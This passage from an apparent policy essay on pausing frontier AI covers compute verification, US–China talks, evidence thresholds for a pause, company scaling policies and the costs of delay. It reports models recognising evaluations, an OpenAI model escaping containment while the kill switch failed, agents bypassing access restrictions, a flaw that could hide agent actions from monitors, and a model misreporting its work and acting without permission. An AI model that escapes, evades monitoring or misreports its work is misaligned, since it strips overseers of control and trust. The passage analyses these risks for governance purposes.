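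Secret sites fall somewhere in between. The table shows how long a hidden group of H100s would take to reach various total numbers of operations, assuming each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its rated peak. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 chips.

| Hidden H100s | Rough price | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
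| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months |

The 16-chip limit therefore works, because 16 chips would need four years to complete one forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips are dangerous, and with their servers and cooling they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, little enough to hide inside an ordinary factory. Finding every chip in China would be difficult. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the same power per chip, that is about a million H100s, and inspectors who lost track of 1% of them would miss 10,000.

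### How much cheating could an agreement survive?

An agreement can survive some cheating if countries expect to do worse by cheating than by complying. In the first table, racing alone is worth 5, mutual racing 2 and mutual compliance 4. Suppose that discovery returns both countries to mutual racing, and that inspectors have a chance D of catching a cheater before it gains anything. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − D) + 2D = 5 − 3D on average, which is less than 4 once D is above one third. If sanctions took a further 3 from the cheater, D would only need to be above one sixth.

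These low figures depend on the prize being modest. If the winner could dominate everyone else permanently, racing while others pause might be worth 20, and inspectors would need an 89% chance of catching the cheater in time. People who expect a decisive advantage and people who expect gradual progress can therefore disagree about whether to sign even if they agree about how good the inspectors are.

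The amount of cheating matters as well as the chance of discovering it. Parrack's estimates imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. If so, a country secretly using 4% of its usual research compute would work at about a fifth of its usual speed and would need 30 months to make up a six-month lead over a leader that had stopped. With 25%, it would need 12 months. This is only a rough guide, because Parrack was comparing laboratories much closer in size. Still, it suggests that an agreement could tolerate a few hidden sites for a year or two, provided inspectors found the large ones. Theft of the leader's weights would be a much more serious threat to the agreement, since it would close the gap at once and require hardly any chips.

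### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should always control nuclear weapons, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University. Outside government, experts from Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, have held 14 rounds of discussion since October 2019.

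The official talks resumed under Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI: a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

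The White House announced the same two results in nearly the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but it called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. It said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still says "AI". The difference is harmless here, though a treaty would need both sides to use the same definitions.

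Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. However, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that suffered something like the July break-in could probably warn the other, but it would not have to, and the other would not have to respond.

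Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump also told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced one new commitment, that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement, and said it had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

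He was right about that, and it may be why the two sides could agree. A general gives up little by keeping a person in charge of launching an attack, and neither country has to train a weaker model. The military commitment, the dialogue and the channel do not limit how fast either country develops AI. The governments achieved two of the five results that the Center for American Progress had hoped for, the hotline and a date for further talks. They have not publicly defined what kind of danger would justify slowing down.

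### China's conditions

Chinese officials say they want cooperation. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi said at its launch that AI must always remain under human control. These statements are compatible with a limit on frontier training but do not include a proposal for one.

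Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV was more specific in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. Its first condition was that the talks distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. Its second was that the United States prove that any rules work on its own companies before asking China to accept them, for instance by having third parties audit Anthropic. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

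The first condition sounds like Wagman's proposal, since both begin with dangers that neither side wants. The condition could also be a way to keep export controls on the agenda. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, so it could classify them as competition and demand that Washington drop them.

According to the Center for American Progress, the United States has mostly met the second condition already. The administration runs a secret system that amounts to licensing for American frontier models. It kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. But a secret system can't reassure a foreign government. American officials could better meet the condition by publishing the rules, which would not slow any American laboratory.

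Chinese experts are cautious about how far talks can go. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao writes that problems of verification and trust rule out much openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems in the near term. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as shared ways of assessing risk, including the risk of losing control of advanced models. Xiao Qian warns that governments may mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack, a mistake the incident channel could prevent. She thinks Washington also has to stop treating China only as a strategic rival. Their essays show what Chinese specialists can say in public, but don't commit the government to anything.

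### Would China keep its word?

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an AI treaty because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone down because it is behind. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports their argument, though no inspectors were looking for it.

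They add that verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. (They note that Claude wrote much of the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.) They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent for as long as possible.

Inspectors struggle to see what a model is doing, but the draft treaty mostly limits the compute used to make one. Verifying that limit takes much the same information as Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, since the United States can't keep chips away from China without tracking where they go. If smugglers can defeat the inspectors, they can defeat export controls too. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement of the controls lets some chips through, and they want it to be stricter. Stricter tracking would also make a treaty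 easier to verify.

Cheating would be a concern for China too. Wagman points out that Chinese leaders would worry about American laboratories advancing in secret. They have some reason to, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models private and OpenAI was slow to disclose its escaped agents.

But the sceptics are right that the United States would find it harder to cheat. American companies have employees who talk to reporters, and customers who sue them over a remark about slowing down. China could more easily order a secret project and punish anyone who revealed it. Equal numbers of inspections would not make up for this, so American negotiators would have reason to insist on more intrusive checks than they would need with a democracy. China might refuse, as the Soviet Union refused more than three inspections a year. The United States would learn something from a refusal without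 having had to stop anything.

### Who should move first?

Supporters of an agreement disagree about what the United States should do while it negotiates. Some, including Carl Shulman, want it to keep its lead until limits are in place. Export controls fit this view well because Washington can offer to relax them. The government tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

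In the stag hunt, a stronger position for one country makes its rival readier to sign, but the stronger country then needs more assurance that the rival will comply. Suppose the American lead makes mutual racing worth 3 to the United States and only 1 to China, instead of 2 to each. China then needs to be only 50% sure that the United States will comply, while the United States needs to be 75% sure about China, up from 67%.

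Chips are also awkward to bargain with. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said in November that few Chinese orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own, so permission to buy more H200s is worth little. Better chips would be a more attractive offer, but they are also what a country would need to break the limits. The United States could reduce this problem by supplying them only to monitored facilities, as the draft treaty would already require. The offer will lose value as China's own production improves, over five to ten years according to estimates that Dodge and Hochberg cite.

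The other group argues that if everyone waits for an agreement, nobody will act. The two governments' public positions support this, since Bessent and CCTV each cite the other country's conduct as a reason to wait. Irving and Lifland would stop first, with a plan to resume if others did not follow.

A treaty can take effect for all its members on the same day, so it doesn't require anyone to go first. The disagreement is about the months or years before that day. The partial nuclear test ban took five years to negotiate, whereas Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. If he is even roughly right, a treaty negotiated at that pace would come too late. The United States would then have to choose between slowing down before it had an agreement and going through the most dangerous period without one.

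## What evidence should start a pause, and what should end it?

Governments and companies that cannot agree to slow AI development now might still agree on what evidence would make them pause it later. They would need an evidence threshold, a finding specified in advance that triggers a pause or allows development to resume. It could be a test score, an escape by an AI agent or a jump in the speed of research. Leading AI companies have published thresholds since 2023, and in August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model because of one.

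### Why tie a pause to evidence?

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that an AI pause could win support from people who disagree about the danger, if it took effect only under certain conditions. He would have paused AI worldwide at once if it had been up to him, and he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if transformative AI came soon. Others found the danger far-fetched, expected researchers to solve it in time, partly by studying stronger models, or thought it small enough that America's lead over other countries mattered more. Karnofsky argued that all of them could support a conditional pause. Someone who expects no danger should also expect the conditions never to be met, and so has little to lose by agreeing.

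Support for a pause rule may be shallow, because a doubter can accept the rule and then dispute every finding that would trigger a pause. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was agreeing that a pause might be needed, since people could revise the conditions later.

Tying a pause to evidence also avoids stopping too early, so alignment researchers can work with more advanced models than an earlier pause would allow. The rule can also state when work resumes, which the 2023 open letter did not. In Karnofsky's ideal version, a pause ends once it is clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another begins before developers go beyond that point. He thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades.

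He was less sure about a pause in one country. He guessed, with very low confidence, that an American law against training runs larger than the existing ones would probably be good even without international enforcement, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He thought an unevenly enforced executive order, which the next president would probably overturn, would be bad. If such a pause collapsed and people felt its supporters had raised a false alarm, development might go faster than if nobody had paused.

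### Who has to prove what?

Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide what happens while the evidence is unclear. Development could continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, or stop until someone shows that it is safe.

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, M the harm from going ahead with a dangerous model, and F the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

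p > F / (F + M)

If going ahead with a dangerous model is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, developers should stop whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 10%. That threshold rises to 90% if stopping needlessly is nine times as bad as going ahead with a dangerous model. People who argue about the burden of proof are therefore often disagreeing about how bad each mistake would be.

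Anthropic has supported both rules. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that every frontier developer bear the burden of making a strong argument for safety once its models pass certain capability thresholds. Ideally, outside bodies would judge whether the argument was good enough.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That puts the burden of proof on the government, and the word "imminent" makes it hard to meet, because a test can show that a model can help design a pathogen but not that anyone is about to use it that way. Safety advocates called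 the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on overriding state laws.

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a court involved, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw two models over a flaw that Anthropic considered trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". A court could check the facts just as well under a lower standard than imminent catastrophe.

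### How often would a test be wrong?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The second column of numbers shows what happens if the models learn to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 40% of the dangerous ones.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
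|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 16 | 8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 12 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 67% | 50% |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 5% | 14% |

Worse tests favour whichever side does not have to prove its case. This test alone would never stop a developer that stops only when p is above 90%, since even a flagged model has only a 67% chance of being dangerous. A developer that stops whenever p is above 10% could at first go ahead with the 76 models that pass. Once the models recognise the test, the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 14%, and this developer can no longer go ahead with any of them.

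A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it also caught 80% of dangerous models, independently of the first, then of every 100 models tested, the two together would miss about one dangerous model instead of four, but would wrongly flag about 15 safe ones. However, a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other, in which case the second adds little.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, so nobody can convert the 96% into a detection rate. But such a high share leaves testers with very little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects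 nothing. Only about 40 of 1,000 trials would provide such evidence. A model that misbehaved in 1% of trials where it suspected nothing would have a 67% chance of getting through all 40 without misbehaving.

Tests can show danger more reliably than safety, because a model can hide an ability but cannot easily fake one it lacks. A high score on a hacking test is therefore stronger evidence that a model can hack than a low score is that it can't. Anthropic recommends that once models do much of the research behind their own safety assessments, developers consider whether the models have manipulated much of the key evidence.

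### Four kinds of trigger

The earliest warning usually comes from measuring what a model can do. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking is a similar threshold. Neither test gives a simple yes or no. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

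A developer can also stop when a safeguard fails. Since August 2026, OpenAI has used automated systems to monitor all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models above a certain capability. The systems are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This applies the rule "stop until shown safe" to a single training run. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

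Some of the monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning. Monitoring also needs a reliable way to stop the run. On 20 September an OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

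Actual incidents are harder to dismiss than test results, but they come later, and outsiders may not hear of them right away. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rule based on incidents has to specify how serious they must be, because a two-week halt for each of these cases would have left OpenAI almost no time to train models.

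The speed of AI-driven research is the hardest trigger to measure. Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, a doubled year's progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

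In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore do most of the research without crossing it, as long as overall progress did not speed up. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage the work they are trusted with, which covers part of the danger of relying on AI this much.

A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also take time to notice. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month. If that rate doubled, the extra progress would take more than four months to reach five points, the amount by which a single new Anthropic model raised the record in November. By then the frontier would have advanced as far as it normally does in eight or nine months. Anthropic's definition allows it to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one,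 which would save time but depends on a forecast.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer should have in place.

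Anthropic's original promise was the clearest. As PC Gamer quotes it, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstripped its safety measures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger.

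The thresholds had already become more flexible by then. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Fixed tests go out of date, and a bad one can force an unnecessary pause, but a company that judges its own argument has more room to conclude that it need not pause.

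The larger change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the old policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives the standard objection to stopping alone, that less careful rivals would move ahead, and adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

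An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. "Highly capable" models are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
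| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A less careful competitor is level or close behind | None |

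The last row follows from the other three and is not in the appendix. In the first situation, Anthropic promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the third, it says it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment". Anthropic has therefore made no promise to delay if a less careful rival is close, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they object to a unilateral pause. The first two commitments would rarely apply. The first requires a significant lead, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week in November 2026. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor, including any Chinese company near the same level.

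The revision thus removed Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, but the company can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April. In July it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix leaves out. It must also publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These rules make a decision to continue more visible but do not prevent it.

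Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the new version is better for reducing risk and that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR told Time that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

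Anthropic has since done more than the new policy seems to require. It stopped some training in the summer of 2026 and delayed pretraining its next model in November, even though a strong rival was level with it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have competitor clauses too. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a model with the same dangerous capability without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce it and stay more protective than the rival. This is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 approach because it limits how far a careless rival can lower OpenAI's standards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption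 of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### Should a developer wait until the last moment?

If alignment research works better on stronger models, a month of pause is more useful just before models become dangerous than years earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, Scott Alexander calls a pause timed this way a "surgical pause". Like his later Plan C, it keeps nearly the whole lead until the end, but a leading company could do it alone, without an agreement. Carl Shulman's objection to an early American slowdown rests on similar reasoning.

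Alexander also acknowledges that nobody may recognise the right moment to pause or know how long the lead is. Supporters of a surgical pause therefore recommend very cautious guesses about both.

Whether a developer should pause early or wait depends on how reliably its tests can spot approaching danger. Suppose a month of pause just before the danger is worth two early months, but a developer that misses the moment gets nothing. If its tests have an 80% chance of spotting the moment, each month of pause saved for later is worth an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 early months. If models recognise the tests and the chance falls to 40%, each saved month is worth only 0.8 early months, and pausing early is better. If a late month is worth two early ones, waiting is better only when the chance of spotting the moment is above 50%.

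A safety margin makes it easier to pause in time. Anthropic once aimed to trigger its safeguards before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) of being dangerous. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that gives about ten months' warning, or five if AI doubles the pace. But Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. Without a reliable margin, a developer might do better to take several short pauses as its models improve than to save its whole lead for one long pause. It would lose some of the benefit of studying the strongest models, but would not have to identify a single right moment to pause.

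### What started and ended the stops of 2026

In 2026, the US government cut off public access to two finished models, while OpenAI halted training twice and cancelled one release.

| What stopped | What started it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | A government order after a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards | The government relaxed its controls on 30 June after working with Anthropic |
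| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's newest models meant for release, for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Stronger isolation and monitoring, though some work stayed on hold |
| Training, evaluations and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, in late September | A model's escape on 20 September | Fixes and attempted break-outs, with training resumed on 1 October |
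| The planned October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on internal alignment tests | Nothing, as OpenAI turned to later models |

Anthropic confirmed the June withdrawal in a statement. The order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models, so Anthropic switched them off for everyone. As far as it could tell, the evidence was a demonstration in which someone got Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The few flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but it was probably right that the same standard of evidence would block almost every new model, since no developer can yet prevent all such bypasses of its safeguards.

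The criteria for ending the withdrawal were no clearer. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, then relaxed the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports no new finding that the models had become safer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Such a scale could make the next decision less arbitrary.

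OpenAI's summer slowdown came closest to following a published threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI decided Astra might be "Critical" at hacking, and its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. It had already stopped some models from running in its research clusters after the Hugging Face break-in. It then let each kind of work resume as it met the new security standard, giving priority to safety research. This approach lets a company restart without having to judge everything safe at once. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that only days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough to carry on.

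The incident that triggered OpenAI's September pause was small compared with the response. A model had found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI said in advance that it would resume after confirming its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The pause ended at most 11 days after the escape. OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training, so ending the pause did not mean it considered that model safe.

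OpenAI set the conditions for restarting after its September halt, ran the tests and judged the results. It announced the restart about three weeks later. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but that they had not checked the fixes. The halt would have been much better evidence that a company can hold itself to a condition if an outside evaluator had had the power to delay the restart.

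The cancelled release shows that tests can still catch a misbehaving model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than earlier models but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than proving that it is safe, but it sets a low standard if the predecessor was itself unsafe. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, about seven weeks later.

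## What does delay cost?

While a developer waits for better evidence, nobody can use the model it would otherwise have built. People may die of diseases that a stronger model could have helped cure. The economy may grow more slowly, and better defences against cyberattacks or engineered viruses may come later. Investors may lose money, and a pause meant to be short might never end.

### Which benefits would have to wait

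A halt in frontier training would leave existing models running, so many of their benefits would continue. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (September 2026) argues that a pause could be even narrower than that. AI improves unevenly because each ability depends on data and exercises that somebody has to pay for. Developers could therefore stop work on automated AI research, long coding tasks and recursive self-improvement while still improving models for biology. According to the essay, nearly all scientific discovery is safe, including work with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

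That is too generous, since designing a pathogen is also biology. General models also do some of the most valuable science. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. Training a model to be that good at mathematics may unavoidably make it better at AI research too. Still, scientists would keep the models that can already do such work and would lose only the improvement from the next ones.

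How much income a delay would lose depends on how much faster AI would make the economy grow. If AI raised growth from 3% to 10% a year (invented figures), a one-year delay would leave incomes about 6% lower in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasted. A two-week halt would lower them by about a quarter of 1%. The loss would be smaller if businesses were still learning to use existing models. In a discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, two participants disagreed about whether robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, but neither expected a pause to change the outcome. One predicted that robots would do so even if a pause began by 2027, and the other was confident that they would not, with or without a pause.

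Nobody has a good estimate of the harm from delaying better defences, because the same models also help attackers. Security teams could keep using existing models to find and fix flaws, and a pause that covered everyone would also deny attackers better models. The main harm would come from dangers that current AI has already created and only better AI could reduce.

A pause could cause financial losses quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the market dropped so far in November 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. A halt at every leading laboratory would probably be a bigger shock than replacing one chipmaker's chief executive. But AI shares fall mainly because investors expect AI to earn less, and the estimate of lost growth already includes much of those lost earnings. Bankruptcies and a recession would be additional costs. Chips left idle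 by a pause would be less of a problem if companies could use them to serve customers.

### How much safety would pay for a year's delay?

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, 0.75% of the people now living would die because of a one-year delay. Adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction would cause the same number of deaths on average, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut that risk by about 0.75 percentage points.

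This figure is an upper bound if only lives count, because no AI would end all death at once. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths in its first year, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI did end all death at once, a two-week halt would need to cut the risk by only 0.03 points. In Gan's two-country model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cut the chance of catastrophe by 51 points. If only lives count, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if the true reduction were a fiftieth of that.

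The answer changes with what people value. Bostrom's equations give a more general break-even point. Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone if people launch it now, m the share of people who die each year without it, and m₁ the share who would die each year after a successful launch. Let ρ be the yearly discount rate, meaning how much less people value next year than this one, and q how many times better life would be afterwards. A short delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk, per year of waiting, by more than

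(m + ρ)(1 − p) − (m₁ + ρ)/q

The table uses a 20% risk at launch and 0.75% deaths a year. The first four rows assume that AI would nearly end death.

| What counts | Break-even cut for a one-year delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lives of people now living | 0.60 |
| Their years of life | 0.53 |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | None |
| Discounted at 3%, with life twice as good after AI | 1.46 |
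| Years of life, if a cure adds only ten years | 0.15 |
| All generations over the next billion years | About 0.0000001 |

Counting years instead of lives makes little difference if AI greatly extends lifespans, because everyone who survives until then gains the same very long life. The choice matters much more if AI only cures diseases. Most people who die are old and might gain ten years from a cure, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person.

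Discounting the future can favor either delaying AI or building it sooner. Someone who values this year more than next gains from putting off a 20% chance of death, even if the chance never falls. But if life after AI would be twice as good, the same impatience makes waiting for it worse.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive now and gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it let medicine keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

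(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That sum compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice most supporters of a pause have in mind. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety research shrinks it at a steady rate r, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

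where m₀ is the death rate before launch. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Long delays make sense mainly when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. With very fast progress the danger is soon gone, and with very slow progress waiting achieves little.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years. Real death rates are low for most of life and then climb. The 170,000 deaths a day amount to a rate of 0.75% a year, so his formula makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column shows what the basic formula gives with a rate of 0.75%.

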